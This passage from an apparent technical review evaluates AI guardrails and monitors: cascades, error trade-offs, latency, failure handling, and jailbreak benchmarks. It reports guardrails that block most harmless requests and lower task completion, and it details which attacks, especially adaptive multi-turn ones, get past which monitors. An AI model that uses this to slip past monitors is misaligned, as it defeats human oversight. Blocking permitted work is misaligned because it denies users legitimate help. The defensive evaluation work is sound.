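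The third system, the two-stage cascade, had the lowest refusal rate, at 360 per million exchanges, compared with 500 for the last, the production system. Both figures include justified refusals, so the extra 140 may not all be mistakes. The measurements also come from different periods, and the production figure is from a month when the team ran the checks in the background without acting on them. Some increase in false alarms is still plausible, given the earlier finding that the probe flags more harmless scientific requests than a classifier does.

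Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the January 2025 paper. Most of that improvement came before the new techniques, since their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%.

### Why the probe and the classifier complement each other

As described earlier, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. A likely reason is that a separate classifier interprets the text, while the probe reads the internal state of the model that is answering. Different training examples probably do not explain the gap, because the team trained the detectors on much the same exchanges. Yang's results fit the same pattern, since rules and judges also use different evidence and missed different cases.

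The two findings measure different things, however. Yang counted how often detectors missed the same inputs, while Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked attempts to obtain dangerous information. Two detectors can rank most attempts differently and still miss the same few. The stronger evidence is that the probe and classifier together stopped more of these attempts than either did alone.

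The cascade loses part of this benefit. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score throughout, the exchange never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have flagged it easily. The differences between the probe's errors and the classifier's therefore help only with the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on.

An operator who suspects that the probe is missing attacks can send a small random sample of its low-scoring traffic to the classifier. Checking 1% of all exchanges this way would raise the production system's cost from 0.055 to about 0.065 in the units above. It would catch few of the missed attacks in time, but it would show which attacks the probe misses and give the team examples for retraining it.

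### A cascade with two thresholds

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade can let an exchange through but cannot refuse it without the second. Kramár and colleagues tested a version for Gemini in which the probe can also make the final decision on the most suspicious prompts. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the prompt.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
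- If the score is between the two, a language-model judge decides.

Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive, the probe allows 900 and flags 20, and the judge decides the other 80. If the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade uses 8% as much compute as sending every prompt to the judge. The earlier formula still applies, but p is now the share of prompts between the thresholds.

To choose the thresholds, the team first sent every validation prompt to the judge, then gradually moved prompts back to the probe from the two ends of the scale, where the probe was most confident. Each step moved prompts from the end that added the least error per judge call saved. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe correctly classified prompts that the judge got wrong. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than the judge alone.

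With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the judge alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%), at about a fiftieth of the judge's cost. The paper gives inconsistent figures, 8% and about 3%, for the share of prompts that reached the judge at the most accurate setting. Passing on more prompts than at that setting made the results worse.

Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars overlap widely, so the cascade's accuracy advantage is uncertain, though the saving is much clearer. Their methods also did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

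The upper threshold is useful when many attacks are obvious, because the system does not have to run the judge to confirm them. But the judge then cannot correct false alarms that the probe scores above the threshold. A company whose customers often ask legitimate questions about security could set that threshold very high, or leave it out as Anthropic did.

In these tests, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage performed better at every level of cost than one with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the calculation left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

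## Missed harms and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a guardrail lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate.

Researchers often measure the attack success rate in jailbreak tests, the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer. This rate depends on the protected model as well as the guardrail. If a guardrail misses 40% of attacks and the model complies with a quarter of those, the attack success rate is 10%. The rate would also be 10% if a guardrail missed every attack but the model complied with a tenth of them.

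### Moving the threshold

If the operator lowers a guardrail's threshold, the guardrail still flags everything it flagged before and may flag more. Misses therefore cannot increase, and false positives cannot decrease.

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful cases follow the same curve, but with an average of 3. At a threshold t,

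false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)  miss rate = Φ(t − 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table adds a better detector, which gives harmful cases an average score of 4.

| Threshold | False positive rate, either detector | Miss rate, weaker detector | Miss rate, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
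| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Raising the weaker detector's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 removes most false alarms but increases the miss rate from 6.7% to about 31%. Switching to the better detector with a threshold of 2.0 instead lowers both error rates from 6.7% to 2.3%.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail detects 90% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it raises

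0.90 × 100 = 90 correct flags and
0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags (1.8%) are correct, and the guardrail misses ten harmful exchanges. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the same guardrail would raise 900 correct flags and 5 false ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A high precision or F1 score on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that the flags an operator's staff see will be correct.

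If π is the share of harmful cases, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Raising detection from 90% to 99% in this example would increase that share only from 1.8% to 1.9%, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.05% would increase the share to about 15%. The extra detection may still be worth more if a single missed case could be catastrophic.

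If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, about 5,000 harmless exchanges fail. If people review the flags instead, at two minutes each, they spend about 170 hours finding 90 harmful exchanges. Heavy users will notice the errors most, since someone who sends 200 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent.

When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false, so the operator can estimate the false positive rate from the share of ordinary traffic that the guardrail flags. Here that share is 0.509%, and the true false positive rate is 0.5%. Misses are much harder to measure. The ten missed exchanges are among almost 995,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer sampling these at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. Developers therefore mostly measure misses with prepared attacks, which may not resemble the ones that real users try.

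### Separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a guarded system's refusals came from the guardrail. These are easy to count because the guardrail blocks with a fixed message that testers can tell apart from the model's own refusals. They tested one text guardrail with two open models, using 100 attacks in each test.

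When the guardrail received the attacks as a deployed system would, it blocked 28 to 30 of them and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the harmful content arrived in a form that the guardrail does not read. It rose to 99% when the test software gave the guardrail the plain request behind each disguised attack, which no deployed guardrail would see. In that test, only 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received them as sent.

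Zhang and colleagues found that four other published test programs could give guardrails the same unrealistic help. They also caution that the share of attacks refused does not measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked attacks anyway. A tester has to run the same attacks without the guardrail to find out what it adds.

### Thirteen guardrails against nine kinds of attack

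Wang and colleagues made that comparison in June 2025. They tested nine guardrails on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13b-v1.5. Four of the guardrails were tested in two versions, making thirteen configurations in all.

The nine attack methods included hand-written prompts, prompts written or refined by software, disguised requests, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. An attack that obtained substantial but incomplete help could therefore count as a failure.

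The team measured false positives with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They also recorded how much delay and graphics memory use each guardrail added. The table gives attack success rates. "Prompt" and "answer" mark which version of a guardrail the team tested, and the answer versions also read the prompt.

| Guardrail | How it works | Average over nine attacks, Llama | Average over nine attacks, Vicuna | Adaptive multi-turn attack, Llama |
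|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 64.9% | 91% |
| GuardReasoner (prompt) | Judge with written reasoning | 13.5% | 15.6% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner (answer) | Judge with written reasoning | 14.1% | 19.2% | 95% |
| WildGuard (prompt) | Judge | 14.3% | 18.5% | 96% |
| GradientCuff | Analyses the protected model's internals | 14.8% | 41.1% | 64% |
| SelfDefend (intent) | Judge that first summarises the user's intention | 15.0% | 19.9% | 94% |
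| WildGuard (answer) | Judge | 15.8% | 22.5% | 95% |
| SelfDefend (direct) | Judge that looks for harmful parts of the prompt | 16.0% | 24.0% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 16.3% | 34.3% | 91% |
| GradSafe | Analyses the protected model's internals | 22.4% | 63.9% | 95% |
| Llama Guard (answer) | Judge with fixed categories | 22.5% | 50.3% | 96% |
| Llama Guard (prompt) | Judge with fixed categories | 22.7% | 50.6% | 91% |
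| Perplexity Filter | Flags improbable text | 23.9% | 57.0% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters copies of the prompt and compares the answers | 30.3% | 53.7% | 85% |

The best guardrail reduced the average by 43% for Llama and by 76% for Vicuna. Vicuna refused far fewer attacks by itself, so a guardrail had more to prevent. However, GradientCuff did much worse with Vicuna than GuardReasoner, WildGuard and SelfDefend did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that GradientCuff depends on the model's internals and Vicuna is less well trained to refuse.

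The multi-turn attack, which adapts to the system's replies, succeeded more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen configurations on Llama. On Vicuna, no guardrail brought its success rate below 90%. Judges that read the answers as well as the prompts did no better. This one attack accounts for about three quarters of the average attack success rate that remains on Llama with the best guardrail. Over the other eight attacks, that guardrail reduced the average from 15.2% to 3.7%, so the overall average understates both how well it handled simpler attacks and how badly it failed against the hardest one.

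SmoothLLM did worse than no guardrail on Llama, almost entirely because of the other multi-turn attack, which succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without it. The result was similar on Vicuna, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM mainly suits one type of attack, which would explain why it helped so little but not why it made matters worse.

They also report the share of attacks that each guardrail missed. The prompt version of Llama Guard stopped about 30% of the attacks on Llama, but the attack success rate fell by only one percentage point because the model would have refused most of those attacks anyway.

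When a guardrail checks answers, this measure counts the harmful answers that got through as a share of all attacks, so the model's own refusals make the guardrail look better. A miss rate would count them as a share of the harmful answers the model wrote. Without a guardrail, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.8% of the hand-written prompts. With GuardReasoner checking the answers, 2.3% got through, and with Llama Guard, 6.1%. If the model answered much the same way each time, GuardReasoner missed about 29% of the harmful answers and Llama Guard about 78%.

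### False positives and delay in the same tests

The direct version of SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, the highest rate in the study. GradientCuff had the highest rate on ordinary instructions, at 8.3%. For a general-purpose chatbot, GradientCuff's rate is more worrying, because most of the prompts it receives resemble ordinary instructions.

Reading the answer helped the judges avoid false alarms. For example, a question about poisons may look suspicious on its own but harmless alongside an answer about first aid. On harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the answer. Attack success on Llama rose only slightly, from 14.3% to 15.8%.

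Checking the model's answers gives a guardrail more information but adds delay. When Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the same judge, the version that checked answers was always slower because it had to wait for the model to finish. Most prompt checks added almost no delay. Against attacks, some made the system faster on average, since the model does not answer blocked prompts. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would rarely get that benefit.

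GuardReasoner was slower than the other prompt checks because it writes out its reasoning first. It also needed the most memory. GradientCuff, which works during the model's computation, was slow as well. Most of the other guardrails added no more than about half a second to harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues combined attack success, the share of attacks passed, delay, memory and false positives into one score, with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranked first. The prompt version of GuardReasoner ranked last despite having the lowest attack success, below even SmoothLLM, which raised attack success. An operator should choose weights that suit the application, or set a maximum rate for each error and compare only the guardrails that stay within those limits.

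The team also tested 203 prompt injections on the guardrails that use language models as judges. None diverted a judge from its task, but the judges detected only a modest share of them.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues tested protected models that were already old, Llama 3 (2024) and Vicuna (2023). Many newer models refuse more attacks without a guardrail. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored 51, Gemini 3 scored 70, GPT-5 scored 90 and Claude 4.5 scored 98. On the one adaptive attack in that test, they scored 5, 20, 75 and 96 respectively.

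If a model already refuses nearly all attacks, adding a guardrail can stop few more from succeeding, but it can still flag as many harmless requests as it would with a weaker model. The guardrail's benefit may therefore shrink with each new model while users face just as many false alarms. The attacks that still succeed may also be the most dangerous, because a more capable model can give attackers more useful help.

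Current models can still be jailbroken. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested seven flagship models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from four companies in the summer of 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for some of them. It did not use attacks that adapt over several steps. In *ADVERSA* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

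These three evaluations test models, so they do not show how much a separate guardrail would add. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) tests a guardrail in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. In its best configuration, 9.0% of attacks succeeded and the guardrail flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts. This evidence is more recent than the Llama and Vicuna results, but it covers one guardrail and one type of attack, and Google has since released stronger models.

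### Whether fewer misses must mean more false alarms

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to let less harm through will make the system less useful, flag more harmless content or add delay. They all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they tested.

The study compared 22 guardrail configurations on five collections of attacks and five of harmless prompts. Ten of the configurations were open-source guardrails or commercial services. The other twelve paired each of four general-purpose models, used as judges, with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and a prompt that asked for written reasoning.

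The results for GPT-4o fit the hypothesis. The detailed prompt improved its F1 score on all five collections of attacks and lowered it on all five collections of harmless prompts. If a collection contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, an F1 score of F means that the judge was right about a share of

F / (2 − F).

With the detailed prompt, the score on one collection of attacks rose from 0.819 to 0.909, so misses fell from about 31% to 17%. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the score fell from 0.975 to 0.962, so false positives rose from about 5% to 7%. The detailed prompt had much the same effect as a lower threshold.

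However, the hypothesis fails when an operator can switch to a better guardrail. Gemini 2.0 Flash with the detailed prompt scored higher than Guardrails AI's service on nine of the ten collections, although it was slower. Enkrypt's own service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten and took about a seventh of the time. Enkrypt has an interest in that result, but if the figures are right, the clearest counterexample to its hypothesis is a customer who switches from Guardrails AI to Enkrypt and gets fewer misses, fewer false alarms and less delay.

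Other tests show similar improvements. In *Capability-Routed Guard*, replacing one component model with o4-mini raised attack success from 9.0% to 14.0% and false positives from 3.2% to 11.6%, so the original component was better on both measures. Both errors also fell when Anthropic replaced its older design with the newer ones in Constitutional Classifiers++. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

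A guardrail that is better for one kind of traffic may be worse for another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content. In *CourtGuard*, ShieldGemma missed most attacks, with an F1 score of 0.056. The tests may also have used different versions and thresholds, so neither result gives a fixed error rate for the product. Operators should test candidates on their own traffic, such as clinical questions for a hospital or account questions for a bank.

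If a nurse and a poisoner send exactly the same question, even the best detector cannot tell them apart by the text alone. Only further information, such as a verified profession, could prevent both a false alarm for the nurse and a missed harm from the poisoner.

### Anthropic's release pause

A developer can also hold back a model until its guardrails improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers had not yet reached the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches.

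A miss rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one, because each missed case could do more damage. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but refuse more legitimate users. With the weaker detector in the table of thresholds, cutting misses from 15.9% to 2.3% raises false positives from 2.3% to 15.9%. The better detector can cut misses to 2.3% while keeping false positives at 2.3%.

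## Latency, compute cost and availability

A guardrail can be accurate and still be too slow, too expensive or out of service when a request arrives. The CSIRO taxonomy has no entry for the delay or cost that guardrails add. In its first version, Shamsujjoha and colleagues mention only in passing that foundation models used as guardrails can need a lot of computation. However, CSIRO's catalogue of design patterns has an entry on guardrails for several types of data, *Multimodal Guardrails*, which lists the computation and cost of real-time processing as a drawback.

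### Latency budgets and percentiles

A latency budget is the longest time a component may take. Engineers usually set it for a percentile. Half of all calls finish within the median time, 90% within the 90th percentile (P90) and 99% within the 99th (P99). Suppose 95 of 100 checks take 20 milliseconds and the other five take a second. The median and the P90 are both 20 milliseconds, the average is 69 milliseconds and the P99 is one second. An operator who looked only at the median would miss the slow checks.

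Slow checks matter more when a task needs many of them. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks takes longer than the P90 is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If the latencies of guardrail checks are independent, the chance that at least one check exceeds its P90 latency is 19% for two checks and 65% for ten. For an agent that calls many tools, the P99 is therefore a better guide than the P90 to what users will experience.

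### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. Before the agent starts, the guardrail compares the user's request with a list of things the agent is supposed to do. It checks the final answer in the same way before the user sees it. Each check must finish before the next step can begin, so both add directly to the response time.

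Uber allows each check a small, fixed share of the application's processing time. The target is less than 100 milliseconds at the P90, which is less than 2% of a five-second answer. On a single accelerator (a chip that runs AI models) handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the P90 was 57 to 61. The P99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests a second. These measurements exclude delays in the network and the application.

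Several design choices make this speed possible:

- The model writes only one token, "allow" or "block". Language models process their input largely in parallel but write one token at a time, so a long answer would take much longer.
- About 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy text that all requests share. The server stores the results of processing this part and reuses them. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, only about 70 are new.
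- The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.
- Uber runs the model on its own servers. Models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet the target because of delays in the network and in serving the requests.

The target also limited Uber's choice of models. The table shows the results for one typical agent. The range for harmless requests covers three test sets.

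| Model | Median latency | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 33–51% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 0–1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 1–4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 16–23% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 7–15% | 7% |

The model Uber chose let through about twice as many attacks as Qwen3-VL-30B, but it was 55 milliseconds faster per check and blocked slightly fewer harmless requests. A company whose agent could do more damage might prefer the slower model. The latencies in the table are much higher than the 19 to 25 milliseconds above. Uber has since replaced its serving software, but that reduced latency by only about 30%, so the two sets of measurements probably differ in other ways.

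A good policy improved accuracy more than a slower model could have. On a benchmark of 2,000 messages, the guardrail allowed 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked when given only a general description of the agent. A list of permitted requests and answers, revised once to correct earlier mistakes, reduced this to 4.7%, while false positives stayed at about 3.6%. The list should add little delay because it is part of the shared text that the server reuses. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly allows less than 2% and wrongly blocks less than 1%.

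The cost of a check depends on how busy the accelerator is. At 50 requests a second, one accelerator handles 180,000 checks an hour. If it rents for $3 an hour, 1,000 checks cost about 1.7 cents. At 5 requests a second they cost about 17 cents, because the operator pays the same rent for a tenth as many checks.

### The cost of checking every tool call

Uber's guardrail doesn't inspect the agent's steps between the request and the answer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, present a model with 4 billion parameters that checks every tool call before it runs. It writes a short analysis before its verdict, about 195 tokens in total. On AgentDojo, the collection of prompt injection tests described earlier, each check took 0.6 seconds and an average task needed 4.22 checks:

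0.6 × 4.22 ≈ 2.53 seconds per task.

The checks took an average of 2.53 seconds per task. This was 7.24% of the total task time, so an average task took about 35 seconds. The share would be higher with a faster agent. If everything except the checks took half as long, they would make up about 13.5% of the total.

The number of checks can also depend on the guardrail, probably in part because an agent often responds to a blocked call by trying another, which also needs a check. With ShieldAgent-THU, a competitor to StepGuard, each check took 0.9 seconds and a task needed an average of 5.86 checks, or 5.25 seconds in total. StepGuard was a third faster per check but more than 50% faster per task, because it needed fewer checks.

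### How StepGuard learned to judge single steps

Real recordings of agents doing harm are rare, so Zheng and colleagues generated training examples with a language model, in four steps:

1. The model plans a task that contains one unsafe action, then simulates the whole run.
2. It keeps the run up to the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and continues the task safely.
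3. It writes a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that the guardrail does not learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.
4. Fixed rules and a language-model judge discard flawed examples. In one batch, only 1,630 of 5,250 groups of examples passed.

The team first trained StepGuard on 3,000 examples with written explanations. This made it too cautious. It judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones.

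A second stage used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more examples. A correct verdict earned half a point, and naming the right type of risk as well earned another half. To correct the imbalance, the team gave more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the model was currently judging less accurately. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the weight for that group was

1 + 2 × the gap in accuracy.

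If the model was 10 percentage points less accurate on safe cases, each safe example counted 1.2 times as much as usual. After this stage, StepGuard correctly classified 78.4% of safe cases and 86.4% of unsafe ones, compared with 75.3% and 88.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The two stages took about 8 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating the examples.

The next table compares StepGuard with TS-Guard, which took 0.92 seconds per check. All the tests used the same agent.

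| Test and measure | No guardrail | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: successful attacks | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm: harm score out of 100 | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

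StepGuard was faster than TS-Guard and stopped more attacks on all three benchmarks, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The paper's main result, 77.3% fewer successful attacks with a 2.8-point drop in completed tasks, covers only AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, completion fell by 18 points, which matters far more to a user whose task fails than a delay of 2.5 seconds.

The team examined 307 false positives from its other tests and found that 44% involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. The third step of data generation was meant to prevent this mistake, so it seems to have worked only partly.

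### Rules, single model calls and repeated model calls

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails that use very different techniques on the same system, a simulated household robot whose plans came from GPT-4o. The study tested them with 300 harmless instructions and with 300 harmful ones under five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the time each guardrail itself took on a harmless task and how it performed against the attacks. For Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, the results are for the versions that read only the text of the instruction, while the range of times covers all versions.

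| Guardrail | How it decides | Time per task | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | One call to a fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | One call to a fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 7.59 s | 82.1% | 23.9% |
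| MADRA | A debate between several language models | 9.72 s | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 7.2% | 5.8% |

Slower guardrails were not reliably safer. RoboGuard took at least twelve times as long as Llama Guard, yet more attacks led to harm with RoboGuard. MADRA did better than both, but its ten-second delay is longer than most people would wait for a robot to start a simple task such as fetching a cup.

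RoboSafe, which Wang and colleagues describe as the strongest defence, interrupted 92.8% of attacks but also 91.0% of harmless instructions. Its verdicts therefore depended very little on whether an instruction was dangerous. An operator could get a similar result with almost no latency by blocking nine out of ten instructions at random. The robot completed 11.3% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% without a guardrail.

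Llama Guard's text check took well under a second, wrongly stopped only 2.7% of harmless instructions and reduced harm by more than half. It looks like the best trade-off of the six for this robot. AgentSpec had a similar false positive rate, 3.4%, but prevented far less harm. It takes almost no time, so an operator could run both.

Llama Guard did not perform better when it checked later or received more data. When it checked the robot's finished plan instead of the instruction, the share of attacks that led to harm was about the same (21.2%, compared with 20.1%), but false positives rose to 21.7%. The robot also had to write each plan before the guardrail could reject it. When Llama Guard received a camera image along with the instruction, the share of attacks that led to harm rose to 28.6%. The team suggests that the ordinary household scene drew the model's attention away from the dangerous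 instruction.

The benchmark also shows how an overhead figure can mislead. With one version of EMBGuard, harmless tasks took on average 0.96 times as long as without any guardrail. The average fell because EMBGuard wrongly blocked some tasks and ended them early, not because the robot worked faster. Measuring delay only on harmless tasks that the guardrail lets through avoids this distortion.

### When the guardrail does not answer

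A guardrail often runs as a separate service. It can crash, become overloaded, answer too late or return text that the software cannot read as a verdict. The system must then either fail open, which lets the behaviour through unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it.

If a system fails closed, it works only while its guardrails work. Suppose the bank's chatbot, its input check and its output check are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All three are available

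0.999³ ≈ 99.7%

of the time. Over a 30-day month, the chatbot would be down for about 130 minutes instead of 43. If it failed open, customers would notice only the 43 minutes, but at least one check would be missing for up to 86 minutes. Running both checks on one server would shorten the total outage, but each failure would remove both checks at once.

The operator must also decide how long to wait for a guardrail's answer before treating the check as failed. At 30 requests a second, about 1% of Uber's checks took longer than 100 milliseconds. If a system with those delays timed out at 100 milliseconds and failed closed, it would block about 1% of requests regardless of content, and up to 2% of exchanges with two checks. That could be more than the classifier wrongly blocks. The timeout should therefore be well above the latency target, so that it catches real failures rather than ordinary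 slow answers.

Some of the actions in the CSIRO taxonomy can also protect the guardrail. The system can retry the check on another server, fall back to a simpler check or keep a spare copy of the guardrail running. Pal and colleagues send requests only to working servers in the same region, so if one server fails, capacity drops but the checks continue. Retries help when one server is stuck, but can worsen the problem when all the servers are overloaded.

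### Limits on input and reasoning

Very long inputs can slow the guardrail down for everyone, so Uber rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of its production traffic, before they reach the guardrail model. Pal and colleagues do not say whether the agent still answers these prompts. If it does, they go unchecked; if it doesn't, and most of them are harmless, the reported false positive rate of less than 1% cannot include them. Operators should count these prompts separately from those the guardrail has classified as safe or unsafe.

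An agent's history grows with every step, so a guardrail that reads all of it will eventually reach its input limit. The system could then drop or summarise the oldest steps, but the guardrail might need one of them to detect a harm that builds up slowly.

A judge that writes out its reasoning also needs a limit on its output. In training, Zheng and colleagues capped StepGuard's responses at 1,024 tokens. At its average speed of about 3 milliseconds per token, a response that long would take around 3.1 seconds, five times as long as usual. A lower cap would shorten the worst case, but StepGuard writes its verdict after its analysis, so a response cut off early may contain no verdict, and the system has to handle that like any other failure.

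### Choosing by the possible harm

While a guardrail is down, the system has no risk score for the case in front of it, and can only use the general rate of harm. Take the earlier payment example, in which letting a harmful payment through costs €950 and blocking a harmless one costs €50. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful, and holding a payment until the guardrail is back costs €0.50 in inconvenience. The expected costs per payment are

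fail open: 0.001 × 950 = €0.95
fail closed: 0.999 × 50 ≈ €49.95
hold the payment: €0.50.

Holding the payment costs least, and failing closed costs by far the most. If a harmful payment cost €1 million instead, failing open would cost €1,000 on average, and failing closed would be the obvious choice for a payment that could not wait.

The general rate of harm may also rise during an outage, because attackers who learn that a system fails open have a reason to wait for a failure or cause one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, suggests runtime policies that tighten under uncertainty or a suspected attack. A system could do this by failing open during a brief, isolated fault and failing closed when failures coincide with unusual traffic.

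The distinction that Shamsujjoha and colleagues draw between hard and soft guardrails settles some cases in advance. A hard guardrail allows no exceptions, so it has to fail closed. For the rest, the operator can choose separately for each action:

| What the system is about to do | If the guardrail does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain opening hours from a help page | Fail open and check the log later | A mistake does little damage |
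| Show a reply that might contain account data | Fall back to fixed rules, and fail closed if they are also down | Nobody can take back a leak |
| Pay a refund | Hold the payment | A short delay is cheap |
| Answer a question about dangerous chemicals | Fail closed | One missed case could be catastrophic |
| Reply to someone in distress | Send a prepared message with a helpline number | Silence could also do harm |
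| Move a robot's arm | Bring the robot to a safe position | Stopping at once might drop what it is carrying |

The easier an action is to undo, the stronger the case for failing open. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions dry runs, staged execution and compensating actions, which reverse the effects of an earlier step. An agent that saves emails as drafts can keep working while its guardrail is unavailable, as long as no email is sent until the checks have run.

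## Where guardrails run, who sets their rules and how they are maintained

The bank could run its check for account numbers in four places: as a library inside the chatbot's program, as a separate process beside it, in a gateway that all the bank's AI applications share, or at the company that supplies the model. The same code could work in all four, but its location determines what else the check can inspect, who can change it and how many applications stop working when it fails.

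### The reference monitor as a test

Computer security has a strict standard for comparing these places. A reference monitor decides whether a program may carry out an operation, such as opening a file. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every operation, and no operation can reach its target by another route.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot alter it or switch it off.
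- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

Suppose the bank's agent has one tool for refunds and another for ordinary transfers. A guardrail that checks only the refund tool fails the first requirement, because the agent can also move money with the transfer tool.

A rule in the model's prompt is not a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that this text can therefore override it. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must still cover every path and a language-model judge still reads text that the agent controls.

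Most guardrails cannot meet the third requirement, since nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters in this sense. But an architect can keep the software that enforces the verdict small. *Agenra* (2026) describes a core that checks each tool call against the state of the task and uses up the necessary approval before the tool runs. Its developers proved properties of this core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system still depends on unproved parts, such as the Python code that passes calls to the core. It also depends on reviewers' judgment, because the core checks only that an approval exists, not whether it was right.

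### Four hosts and NeMo Guardrails

| Host | What it can inspect | Who can change it | How traffic can miss it | What fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the application | Anything the application's code handles, including intermediate steps | The application's developers, and possibly other code in the same program | A developer leaves a step unchecked | One application |
| Separate process | Whatever the application sends to it or through it | Whoever has permission to change its settings | The application has another connection | The application it serves |
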